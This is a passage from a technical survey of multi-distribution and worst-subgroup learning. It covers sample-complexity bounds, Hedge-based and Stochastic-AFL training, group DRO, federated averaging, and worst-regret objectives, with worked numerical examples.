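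In the worst case, learning from a single distribution takes about d/ε² examples. Suppose a plan fixed in advance allots fewer than that to subgroup k, which is such a worst case, while every other subgroup consists of one input that all hypotheses label correctly. The worst-subgroup loss is then the loss on subgroup k, and examples from the other subgroups carry no information about it. Since any subgroup could be the hard one, the plan has to allot about d/ε² examples to each. A learner that could revise its plan would soon detect that the other subgroups were easy and draw its remaining examples from subgroup k.

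### When some hypothesis is perfect

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) introduced the problem in *Collaborative PAC Learning* for the case where one hypothesis has zero loss on every subgroup. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In that case, learning on a single distribution takes only about d/ε examples. With several subgroups, the learner trains a hypothesis on an equal mixture of them until its average loss is at most ε/2. By Markov's inequality, its loss exceeds ε on at most half of them. The learner then tests the hypothesis on about 1/ε examples from each subgroup to find those where it has low loss, sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest, so 50 subgroups take at most six rounds. Each round uses about d/ε examples for training and at most p/ε for testing.

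If each subgroup can have its own predictor, the total number of samples is at most about ln p times the number needed to learn one subgroup. For a single shared predictor, Blum and colleagues had a factor of (ln p)². The following year, *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyen and Zakynthinou, 2018) and *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) reduced this to ln p. Chen and colleagues also stated that the factor ln p is unavoidable when p is at most polynomial in d. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, later found a small error in the proof of that lower bound. Their algorithm avoids the factor for finite classes when p is much smaller than log |H|.

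Setting subgroups aside doesn't work when no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose OPT is 20%, and the trained hypothesis has an error rate of 0% on a third of the subgroups and 30% on the others. Its average error rate is 20%, which matches OPT, but it exceeds OPT on two thirds of the subgroups. Markov's inequality doesn't apply to the excess over OPT because the excess can be negative.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

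The general method treats training as a game. The learner picks hypotheses, and an adversary picks the mixture on which to judge them.

1. The adversary starts with equal weights, λ_k = 1/p.
2. In round t, the learner finds a hypothesis h_t that nearly minimises the loss on the current mixture.
3. The adversary estimates the loss of h_t on each subgroup, multiplies λ_k by exp(η L_k(h_t)) for a small step size η, and rescales the weights to sum to one.
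4. After T rounds, the output is a randomised predictor that picks one of h_1, …, h_T at random.

The rule in step 3 is called Hedge, or multiplicative weights. With a suitable η, it guarantees that the average loss on the adversary's mixtures is at most 2√(log p / T) below the average loss on any single subgroup. The hypothesis that achieves OPT has loss at most OPT on every mixture. If the learner is always within ε/2 of the minimum, then for every subgroup k,

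average over t of L_k(h_t) ≤ OPT + ε/2 + 2√(log p / T).

The left side is the randomised predictor's expected loss on subgroup k. Setting T = 16 log p / ε² makes the right side OPT + ε. For 50 subgroups and ε = 0.1, T is about 6,300 rounds.

The game separates two tasks that uniform convergence combines. The learner needs many examples to search H, but it searches on only one mixture at a time. The adversary has to check all p subgroups, but it tests only one hypothesis, so the number of examples it needs does not depend on d. However, the game takes many rounds, and if the learner draws d/ε² fresh examples in each, the total grows like d/ε⁴. For 50 subgroups, this is more than the fixed plan needs once ε is below about 0.14.

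Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao solved this problem for finite classes. Their learner also uses Hedge, with a weight on each hypothesis, and needs only one example from the current mixture per round. The adversary draws one example from each subgroup and reuses these p examples for p rounds, so each round requires two new examples on average. The total is of order (log |H| + p log(p/δ))/ε². They also proved a lower bound of the same order, up to a difference inside the logarithm. For an infinite class, the learner first needs a finite set of hypotheses that approximates H on every subgroup, and building it takes another d/ε examples from each.

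Awasthi and colleagues posed as an open problem whether (d + p)/ε² samples are enough to learn every class of VC dimension d. Two papers answered it in December 2023, one by Peng and the other, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023). The table gives each bound at d = 100, p = 50 and ε = 0.05, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | In units of 1/ε² |
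|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | pd/ε² | 5,000 |
| Fresh sample in every round (Awasthi and colleagues) | d/ε⁴ + p/ε² | 40,050 |
| Finite approximation of H (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao) | (d + p)/ε² + pd/ε | 400 |
| Recursion (Peng) | (d + p)/ε² · (p/ε)^o(1) | 150, times a slowly growing factor |
| Reused samples (Zhang and colleagues) | (d + p)/ε² | 150 |

*Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still cites the last two results as the nearly optimal ones for VC classes.

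### Two ways to save samples

In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the learner keeps one growing dataset and reuses all of it. The weighted empirical loss is accurate for every hypothesis and every mixture if each m_k is at least about λ_k(d + p)/ε². The p comes from a union bound over mixtures, as in the cover bound. Because the weights change, the dataset has to be large enough for the highest weight each subgroup ever has. Its total size is therefore

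(d + p)/ε² × Σ_k (highest weight of subgroup k in any round).

The sum can range from 1 to p. If the adversary could put nearly all the weight on any one subgroup, the sum would be close to p and the saving would disappear.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum grows only like a power of a logarithm, because Hedge changes the weights slowly. Raising a subgroup's weight from below 1/8 to 1/4 generally takes about 1/ε² rounds. The weight can rise faster only while the learner's loss on the mixture is well below OPT, and the guarantee for Hedge limits how often that happens. At most eight subgroups can have weight 1/8 or more at once. Since the game lasts about (log p)/ε² rounds, only a logarithmic number of subgroups can reach a weight of 1/4. For smaller weights, the proof groups subgroups whose weights rise at the same time.

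Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. Hedge needs fewer rounds if the losses lie in a narrow range. Peng's algorithm calls a cruder version of itself to find hypotheses whose loss is at most OPT + √ε on every subgroup, and it discards hypotheses in a way that makes it safe to round losses below OPT − √ε up to that value. This cuts the number of rounds from 1/ε² to 1/ε and the total number of samples from (d + p)/ε⁴ to (d + p)/ε³. Repeating this step on the improved algorithm gives exponents of 8/3, 5/2 and so on, approaching 2. According to Zhang and colleagues, Peng's algorithm takes exponential time even if training on one mixture is easy, whereas theirs only needs a routine that minimises weighted empirical loss.

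These results describe how sample sizes grow, but the constants are huge. For d = 100, 50 subgroups, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the settings printed in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm require at least 8 trillion examples. With a fixed equal split, applying the standard VC bound to each subgroup gives about 10 million. The large constants probably come from the proof rather than the method, but the ratio of 5,000 to 150 can't be used to predict how many examples a developer would save.

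Zhang and colleagues extend the result to Rademacher complexity by replacing d/ε² with the sample size at which the complexity falls below a small multiple of ε on every mixture. Checking each subgroup alone is not enough, because the complexity can be higher on a mixture than on any of its subgroups. For example, suppose each of the p subgroups consists of a single input, and H contains every way of labelling the p inputs. With n examples, the complexity on an equal mixture is then about √p times that on any one subgroup.

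### Randomised and deterministic predictors

The guarantee applies to a random choice among h_1, …, h_T. Randomising can do better than any single predictor. If the same input has opposite labels in two subgroups, a deterministic predictor is always wrong on it for one subgroup, while a coin toss is wrong half the time for each.

However, a single hypothesis drawn from the list may be much worse than the average. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example with p inputs, one for each subgroup, and p hypotheses, each wrong on a different input. A random choice has an expected error rate of 1/p on every subgroup, but any hypothesis a developer draws and deploys is always wrong on one of them. Drawing a new hypothesis for every prediction avoids this, but the same person may then get different answers on different days.

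A majority vote over the list is deterministic, and in this example it makes no mistakes if p is at least 3. In general, whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice that of the random choice. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao therefore guarantee 2·OPT + ε for the vote. This guarantee is good enough if OPT is 1%, but too weak if OPT is 20%.

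On-demand sampling loses its advantage in the worst case if the learner must return a single hypothesis from H. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding one within ε of OPT then still takes on the order of pd/ε² examples. The remaining option is a deterministic predictor outside H, such as a rule that combines several hypotheses. Larsen and colleagues show that finding one is computationally hard in general, under the standard complexity assumption that BPP ≠ NP. Their proof uses pairs of subgroups that contain the same inputs with opposite labels. To do equally well on both, a predictor has to label exactly half of those inputs positive, and splitting many overlapping sets evenly is known to be computationally hard. It is still open whether a deterministic predictor can be learned from few samples given unlimited computing time.

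The hardness disappears if every subgroup has the same distribution of labels for any given input. Larsen and colleagues then randomly choose one hypothesis for each possible input and use it every time that input appears. The errors average out over many inputs, and the algorithm separately handles any input common enough to upset the average. This takes about p/ε² additional examples. If the subgroup is known at deployment, a developer can meet the condition by including it in the input, because two subgroups then never share an input. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, averaging the parameters over rounds gives a deterministic model directly.

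### Label noise and the cost of labels

With a perfect hypothesis, the cost is about (d + p)/ε, and without one it is (d + p)/ε². Many real problems lie in between: one classifier is best for everyone, but some labels are wrong at random. For a single distribution, a constant rate of noise below one half still allows the faster rate of d/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this does not extend to several subgroups. With 25% of labels wrong, the cost is of order

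d/ε + p · min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term is the number of examples needed for testing. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples. The alternative is to learn the best classifier from that subgroup's own data, which takes d/ε examples, and compare it with the one being tested. With d = 100, p = 50 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 22,000 examples instead of the 3,000 one might have hoped for. At ε = 0.01 it gives about 510,000, no better than learning every subgroup separately. The lower bound holds even if each subgroup can have its own predictor, so the need to compromise between subgroups doesn't explain it. If the noise rate is below about ε, the extra examples aren't needed.

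Hanashiro and colleagues also consider the stricter goal of coming within ε of the lowest possible error on each subgroup when the noise rates are unknown and may differ. This requires at least another p√d/ε examples, or 10,000 at ε = 0.05.

Labels often cost more than inputs, so active learning tries to use fewer of them by requesting only informative ones. The method in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) discards hypotheses in stages, halving the tolerated error at each stage. The number of labels it needs depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly the region where the surviving hypotheses disagree shrinks as they approach the best one. The coefficient is of order √d for linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but 1/ε in the worst case. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) analyses the weighted loss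 through the largest ratio λ_k/m_k, the quantity that Zhang and colleagues control, and obtains smaller errors when the loss is small.

### Collecting in a few batches

Few developers can choose which subgroup to sample before each example, but many can request data in batches. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many batches are necessary. If some hypothesis is perfect, three batches are enough to reduce the number of examples needed from pd/ε to about (d√p + p)/ε, and the smallest possible number with r batches has a factor of p raised to a power of order 1/r.

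The lower bound uses subgroups of very different difficulty. For example, suppose that 89 of 100 subgroups need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000 each and one needs 10,000, and that the learner doesn't know which is which. A single batch has to take 10,000 from each subgroup, a million in all. With three batches, the learner takes 100 from each subgroup, then 1,000 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 10,000 from the last, for a total of 31,000. With two batches, it has to skip one of these steps, and the best total is about 110,000.

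When no hypothesis is perfect, about √p batches are enough to reach a sample size of (d + p)/ε², ignoring logarithms. For 50 subgroups, that is roughly seven batches. It is not known whether a handful would be enough. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that doing much better would require a new kind of algorithm, because most existing ones fit a framework in which the number of batches must grow as a power of p.

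### Buying more data from one subgroup

For a developer who can afford more data and has a target mixture λ, the best subgroup to buy from is the one with the largest λ_k/m_k, because one more example from subgroup k reduces Σ_j λ_j²/m_j by about λ_k²/m_k². If an example from subgroup k costs c_k, the developer should compare λ_k/(m_k√c_k) instead. In the earlier example with samples of 9,000 and 1,000 and an even target, another 1,000 examples from the smaller subgroup raise the effective sample size from 3,600 to about 6,500, while another 1,000 from the larger raise it only to 3,636.

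If the target is unknown, the adversary's average weights in worst-mixture training are a reasonable choice for λ, since they show which subgroups determine the worst case. But a subgroup can have a high loss because its labels are noisy, and the weights would then keep favoring it even though more data wouldn't help. Before buying more data, the developer should train with half of that subgroup's existing data and then with all of it. Suppose its error rate falls from 26% to 24%. If the avoidable part of the error shrinks like 1/√n, doubling the data again will lower the error rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and the most that further data can lower it is about 4.8 points. If the error rate hardly moves, better labels or more informative inputs are probably a better use of the money.

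A developer does better to buy data in two or three batches than all at once, and to retrain the model and measure every subgroup's loss after each batch. With 1,000 test examples per subgroup, the developer can measure each error rate to within about three percentage points. The final test needs fresh examples, because the earlier results influenced which data the developer bought.

A developer who can collect only once needs the full pd/ε² examples for a guarantee that covers every subgroup, however hard each turns out to be. A weaker guarantee needs fewer. If no subgroup will make up more than 10% of the target, an equal split over 50 subgroups has a skewness of at most 5, and the number of examples needed falls from 5,000/ε² to about 500/ε². A developer who already knows how many examples each subgroup needs can also collect fewer. In the example with 100 subgroups, a single batch of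 28,900 would be enough.

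## Training for the worst mixture

Once the data are in, the developer can use pooled training or worst-mixture training, which looks for the hypothesis with the lowest worst-mixture loss.

### Why pooling can fail with unlimited data

The two aims can conflict even if the learner knows every D_k exactly. Mohri and colleagues prove this with two subgroups, a single input x and two classes, 0 and 1. In the first subgroup the label is always 1. (The preprint misprints this definition, but its calculation is right.) In the second subgroup the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model gives class 1 some probability q, and its loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. The expected losses are

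L_1 = log(1/q) and L_2 = ½ log(1/q) + ½ log(1/(1 − q)).

If the two samples are the same size, three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so pooled training sets q = 3/4. Then L_1 is log(4/3), or 0.29, and L_2 is log(4/√3), or 0.84. L_2 is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. L_1 is also log 2 there, so worst-mixture training chooses q = 1/2. Its worst loss is 0.14 lower than that of pooled training, however much data the learner has.

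Unequal sample sizes make the difference larger. If the first subgroup supplies 99% of the data, pooled training gives q = 0.995, and L_2 rises to 2.65. L_2 grows without bound as q approaches 1.

Pooling fails here because the best prediction for the same input differs between subgroups. If a single hypothesis had the lowest loss in H on every subgroup, it would also have the lowest loss on every mixture, and any other hypothesis with the same pooled loss would match its loss on each subgroup. Pooling would then succeed with enough data. In this example, adding the subgroup to the input would remove the conflict.

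### The regularised objective

Mohri and colleagues' training objective has a counterpart to each main term of their bound:

min over h in H of max over λ in conv(Λ) of [ L̂_λ(h) + γ‖h‖ − μ χ²(λ‖r) ].

Here conv(Λ) contains every weighted average of mixtures in Λ, and r_k = m_k/m is subgroup k's share of the training data. The developer chooses the constants γ and μ. The norm ‖h‖ measures the size of the model's parameters and corresponds to the complexity term. For linear models, for example, the complexity of the class with norm at most B is proportional to B. The chi-squared divergence equals the skewness minus one and corresponds to the skewness term.

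Mohri and colleagues subtract the skewness term, although the bound adds it, because they use it to shrink Λ. They start from the chi-squared ball around the training proportions, then replace its fixed limit on skewness with a penalty on the adversary's choice of λ.

If Λ is the full simplex, the inner maximum has a simple form. Let L̄(h) be the pooled loss. Setting derivatives to zero gives the worst weights,

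λ_k = r_k [ 1 + (L̂_k(h) − L̄(h)) / (2μ) ],

provided that μ is large enough for none of them to be negative. The maximum, leaving out γ‖h‖, is then L̄(h) + V(h)/(4μ), where V(h) is the variance of the subgroup losses with weights r_k. The learner is therefore minimising the pooled loss plus a penalty for unequal losses. Suppose the losses are 0.2 and 0.6, the second subgroup has 10% of the data and μ is 0.1. The adversary gives that subgroup a weight of 28%, whereas without the penalty it would give it 100%. If the subgroup had only 1% of the data, its weight would be 3%, so a penalty of this strength does little for very small subgroups.

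*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) proposes an adjustment in the opposite direction, adding C/√m_k to the training loss of subgroup k because a small subgroup's training loss is likely to understate its expected loss by more. With C = 2, a subgroup of 100 examples gets an extra 0.2 and one of 10,000 gets an extra 0.02. This adjustment suits a developer who has to protect a small subgroup, while the chi-squared penalty suits one who thinks mixtures dominated by that subgroup are unlikely.

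### Stochastic-AFL

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient of an average from a few examples, but the highest subgroup loss is not an average. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on each of two subgroups. The higher expected loss is 0.5, but drawing one example from each subgroup and taking the higher loss gives 0.75 on average. Mohri and colleagues avoid this bias by treating λ as a second set of variables, since the loss for a fixed λ is an average. Their algorithm, Stochastic-AFL (for "agnostic federated learning"), runs as follows, with w for the model's parameters and the penalties left out.

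1. Start with any w_0 in the permitted set W and any λ_0 in Λ.
2. In each round, draw some examples and use them to compute unbiased estimates of the gradients of L̂_λ(w) with respect to w and λ.
3. Move w a small step against its gradient. If this takes it outside W, replace it with the nearest point in W.
4. Move λ a small step along its gradient, and replace it with the nearest point in Λ.
5. After T rounds, output the average of w_1, …, w_T.

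The gradient with respect to λ_k is L̂_k(w), so step 4 shifts weight towards subgroups with high losses. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the losses are (0.2, 0.6) and the step size is 1. The gradient step gives (0.7, 1.1), and projecting onto the simplex subtracts 0.4 from each coordinate, so the new weights are (0.3, 0.7). To include the chi-squared penalty, the learner subtracts 2μλ_k/r_k from the k-th component of the gradient.

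The algorithm outputs an average because w and λ can cycle. When one subgroup has the higher loss, it gains weight, and the model improves on it at the other's expense. The other subgroup then has the higher loss, and the weight moves back. Mohri and colleagues also describe an "optimistic" version, which their convergence proof does not cover. It replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one and outputs the last w.

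The learner can estimate the gradients in step 2 in several ways. For λ, it can pick a subgroup uniformly at random, draw one example from it, and record p times the example's loss for that subgroup and zero for the others. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be as high as p²M². Drawing one example from every subgroup instead reduces that bound by a factor of p.

Mohri and colleagues compare two methods of estimating the gradient with respect to w. The per-domain method draws one example from every subgroup and weights the gradients by λ_k. The weighted method picks subgroup k with probability λ_k and uses the gradient of one example from it. Suppose gradients have the same variance σ_I² within every subgroup, and let σ_O² be the variance between the subgroups' average gradients under λ. The per-domain estimate has variance σ_I² Σ_k λ_k² and requires p gradients, one per subgroup.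 Averaging p weighted draws requires the same number of gradients and gives a variance of (σ_I² + σ_O²)/p.

With equal weights, Σ_k λ_k² is 1/p, so the per-domain method is at least as good as weighted draws. If one of ten subgroups has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the sum is 0.28, and weighted draws are better unless σ_O² is more than about 1.8 times σ_I². If one subgroup has all the weight, the per-domain method wastes nine of every ten gradients. A learner could start with the per-domain method and switch to weighted draws if the weights become concentrated, although Mohri and colleagues used the per-domain method throughout their experiments.

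### The convergence guarantee

Suppose that the loss is convex in w, W is convex and bounded, and the gradients are bounded. With suitable step sizes, the worst-mixture training loss of the output exceeds the lowest possible value by at most, on average,

3R_W √( (σ_w² + G_w²)/T ) + 3R_Λ √( (σ_λ² + G_λ²)/T ).

R_W and R_Λ are the maximum lengths of w and λ. G_w and G_λ are the maximum lengths of the gradients with respect to w and λ, and σ_w² and σ_λ² are the variances of the estimates of those gradients. Because the error shrinks like 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many rounds.

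The proof treats w and λ as players in a game. A player's regret is how much more it could have gained over the T rounds by using the best fixed choice in hindsight. Convexity implies that the error of the averaged output is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by T. The standard analysis of gradient descent shows that each regret grows at most like √T, which gives the theorem.

With one example from each of ten subgroups per round and M = 1, the second term is at most 3√(20/T), which falls to 0.1 after 18,000 rounds. The theorem concerns only the training loss, so the developer still needs the generalisation bound.

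Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. The guarantee can still apply when training changes only the last layer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO to shifts within subgroups. It proves a 1/√T rate for convex losses on fixed features and notes that this result does not cover training the whole network.

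### Group DRO and exponential weights

Sagawa and colleagues instead update the weights with Hedge, the exponential rule from multi-distribution learning. In each round, their algorithm picks a subgroup uniformly at random, draws one example from it and updates that subgroup's weight. It then takes one gradient step on that example, with a step size proportional to the new weight, rather than finding the best hypothesis for the current mixture.

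If both subgroups' losses are available, the exponential update with a step size of 1 moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.40, 0.60), a smaller change than projected ascent makes. If the losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.6 for three rounds, projected ascent would reach (0, 1) and the exponential update would reach (0.23, 0.77). Exponential weights never reach zero, but small ones can take many rounds to recover. If a subgroup's weight has fallen to one in a million and its loss then stays 0.4 higher than the other's, the exponential update needs about 35 rounds to raise that weight to one half, whereas projected ascent would take it from zero to above one half in three.

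Both methods move the weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which switched to the worst subgroup in each round, could be unstable. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) explains how this can happen in federated learning. When several clients have similar losses, noise keeps changing which one appears worst, and training oscillates. The paper's method uses a softmax to spread the weight over clients, so clients with similar losses get similar weights.

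For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-mixture solution also minimises the ordinary weighted loss for some fixed mixture. They also show that this can fail without convexity. An example with the same structure as their counterexample has two subgroups and three hypotheses, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third hypothesis has the lowest worst loss, but it doesn't minimise the weighted loss for any fixed weights, because one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Choosing between the first two at random with equal probability would give an expected loss of 0.5 on each subgroup, which is lower than the third's 0.6.

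### Better convergence rates

Sagawa and colleagues' error bound for convex losses shrinks like 1/√T but contains a factor of p, partly because they pick subgroups uniformly even when most have little weight. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about p² log p/ε² examples. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023), Zhang, Bai and colleagues draw one example from every subgroup in each round and get an error of order √(log p / T), which requires p log p/ε² examples in total. This total is 50 times smaller for 50 subgroups and is within a factor of log p of the known lower bound.

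They also reach this total with one example per round. The learner picks a subgroup according to the current weights and divides the value it observes by roughly the probability of picking that subgroup, so that rarely sampled subgroups count fully. This is a bandit problem, in which a player sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

One example per round means many rounds, while one from every subgroup may be impractical if, say, only a few annotators are available that day. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, allow the number to change from round to round. If it is r_j in round j, the error after t rounds is of order

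(1/t) √( p log p × Σ_j 1/r_j ).

When r_j is at least two, the algorithm picks one subgroup according to its weights and the rest uniformly from the others. When r_j is one, it adds a small constant to the probability it divides by, which prevents very large estimates but introduces a slight bias. The developer doesn't have to choose T in advance and can stop at any time. If r_j is always r, the total is again about p log p/ε² examples, so larger batches reduce the number of rounds but not the amount of data.

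Training can require even fewer examples if only a few subgroups can ever be the worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers problems in which, for every model, at most β subgroups have losses clearly above those of the rest. After an initial sample from every subgroup, whose size depends on the margin between the two sets but not on ε, the number of further examples grows with β/ε² instead of p/ε². With 50 subgroups and β = 3, this greatly reduces the total when ε is small. If the margin is narrow, the initial sample may require more examples than are saved later.

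For neural networks, the latest guarantees are much weaker. In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) bound the number of rounds needed to make the gradient of a smoothed version of the worst-client loss smaller than ε. When this gradient is small, small changes to the model no longer help much, but the loss may still be far above the minimum. Their bound is of order (log p)²/ε⁸, compared with p^(7/2)/ε⁸ for simultaneous gradient steps like those of Stochastic-AFL. With p = 100 clients, (log p)² is about 21 and p^(7/2) is 10 million.

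Their method, AFL-BR, uses exponential weights but resets them to be equal after every block of about √T rounds. As the model changes, a different client can become the worst, and without resets its weight might by then be so small that it would take a long time to recover. In an experiment on handwriting recognition, each client was one writer. With 20 or 50 writers, AFL-BR needed about as many rounds as an existing method, DRFA, to reach a target accuracy on the worst writer. With 100 to 1,000 writers it needed fewer, as the theory would suggest.

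### Training across many phones

Running Stochastic-AFL on phones would take hundreds of thousands of rounds of communication. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapt it in two ways. They define subgroups by type of data or by groups of clients, not by individual phones, and they let each phone take many training steps between communications. In each round of their algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg:

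1. The server divides each λ_k by the average number of examples from subgroup k per round over recent rounds. It sends the resulting scale factors α_k, along with the current model, to a random set of phones.
2. Each phone measures the model's loss on its examples from each subgroup, then trains the model for several passes over its own data, weighting examples from subgroup k by α_k.
3. The server averages the returned models, giving each phone a weight equal to the sum of α_k over its examples.
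4. The server multiplies each λ_k by the exponential of a step size times the average loss on subgroup k, and rescales.

Suppose recent rounds had 900 examples from one subgroup and 100 from another, and λ is (0.5, 0.5). A phone with 20 examples from the first subgroup gets a weight of 20 × 0.5/900, or 0.011. A phone with 10 from each gets 0.056, five times as much. The server uses counts from recent rounds because it has to send the scale factors before it knows what data the selected phones hold.

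The server needs only totals across phones, so the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals sums but not individual contributions. The extra communication is four numbers per subgroup per phone, which is negligible compared with the size of the model.

The update gives too little weight to rare subgroups. If none of the selected phones has examples from a subgroup, the server sets that subgroup's loss to zero for the round, which lowers its weight relative to the others. A subgroup with a loss of 4 that appears in half the rounds has an average recorded loss of 2, so it would gradually lose weight to a subgroup with a loss of 3 that always appears. Dividing each recorded loss by the probability that the subgroup appears, as the bandit methods do, would correct this.

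Taking several local steps between communications can also lead training to the wrong solution. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that local training with a constant step size generally does not converge to the minimax solution, even without sampling noise. This happens even when the weights are fixed. Suppose one client's loss is x²/2 and another's is 9(x − 1)²/2. Their average is lowest at x = 0.9. If each client takes ten steps of size 0.1 before the server averages the results, training settles at about x = 0.61, because the second client gets close to its own optimum in the first few steps and barely moves after that.

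Sun and Wei correct each local step by the difference between the global and local gradients at the start of the round. With full gradients and a small enough constant step size, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the objective is strongly convex in w and strongly concave in λ, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in each. Worst-mixture loss is linear in λ, so it is not strongly concave by itself. For smooth convex losses, adding Mohri and colleagues' chi-squared penalty and a squared norm of w would satisfy both conditions.

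In *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025) use "agnostic" to mean that the server does not know how often each client is available. Their algorithm does not train for the worst mixture, despite its similar name.

### Noisy subgroups and regret

In the first example, the second subgroup's labels are coin tosses, so no model can have a loss below log 2 on it. Worst-mixture training results in q = 1/2, which is the best prediction for that subgroup but takes no account of the other. This lowers the second subgroup's loss from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises the first's from 0.29 to 0.69. More generally, a subgroup with very noisy labels can keep most of the weight throughout training even when the model can hardly improve on it.

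Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the worst regret instead. The regret of h on a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any hypothesis in H on that distribution. In the example, the lowest expected losses are 0 and log 2. The worst regret is smallest where the two regrets are equal, which is when q = 4(1 − q), or q = 0.8.

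| Training aim | q | Loss on first | Loss on second | Regret on first | Regret on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Worst loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The two robust methods move q in opposite directions from its value under pooling. Mohri and colleagues' example against pooling therefore depends on measuring performance by loss. When performance is measured by regret, the pooled model is much better than the worst-mixture model.

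Agarwal and Zhang give an example with squared loss. Every value in one subgroup is 0.1, those in the other are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone. Predicting 0.3 gives a loss of 0.04 on the constant subgroup and 0.29 on the noisy one, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss therefore leads to 0.6, which lowers the noisy subgroup's loss by 0.03 but raises the other's by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret leads to 0.3. If the learner could predict any number, the worst loss would be lowest at 0.5, the noisy subgroup's mean, and the worst regret at 0.3, halfway between the two means.

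Minimizing the worst regret over the subgroups also minimizes the worst regret over all their mixtures. The lowest achievable loss on D_λ is the minimum of functions that are linear in λ, so it is concave. A model's regret is its own loss, which is linear in λ, minus this concave function, so the regret is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex, where the mixture is a single subgroup. The training algorithm changes only in its exponential update, which uses each subgroup's regret in place of its loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) studies stochastic algorithms for this objective.

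The learner first has to estimate the lowest achievable loss on each subgroup. Agarwal and Zhang use the lowest training loss, which works well when samples are large relative to the complexity of H. But a large neural network can fit a small subgroup's training labels perfectly, however noisy they are. The estimate is then zero, so regret equals loss and the correction has no effect. A safer estimate would be the lowest loss that any of several trained models achieves on held-out examples from that subgroup.

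Agarwal and Zhang also consider dividing each regret by a measure of how unreliable its estimate is. For a single subgroup k, the divisor is roughly √(m/m_k), the square root of the subgroup's skewness. If one hypothesis is best for every subgroup, the regret on subgroup k is then at most of order 1/√m_k, ignoring the complexity of H. Without the division, the bound for every subgroup depends on the size of the smallest sample. Regret can also be easier to estimate than loss. For squared loss and a convex class, sampling error adds only about 1/m to the worst regret if some hypothesis has almost no regret on any subgroup, while the error in the worst loss can remain of order 1/√m.

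But regret can be misleading when a hypothesis that is useless overall does very well on one subgroup. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three hypotheses, shown here with a small difference in loss set to 0.01.

| Hypothesis | Loss on first | Loss on second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

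Minimising the worst regret selects B, although C is far better on the second subgroup and only slightly worse on the first. B and C both have large regret on the first subgroup because A does much better there. Minimising the worst loss instead selects C.

If the concern is a few outlying subgroups, Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise that minimises the average loss of the k worst subgroups and requires no baselines. This is the same as capping every weight at 1/k. With k = 4, one noisy subgroup can have at most a quarter of the weight, but it will usually keep that quarter throughout training.

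The choice between loss and regret also depends on why a subgroup's lowest achievable loss is high. Suppose the best speech model a company could train for African American speakers has an error rate of 24%, and the best it could train for Caucasian American speakers has an error rate of 12%. A shared model with error rates of 26% and 16% has regrets of 2 and 4 percentage points, so minimising the worst regret would shift effort towards Caucasian American speakers, who already have the lower error rate. If the 24% comes from poor recordings or missing vocabulary, better data could lower it, and the company should not treat it as unavoidable.

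## Combining models trained on separate sources

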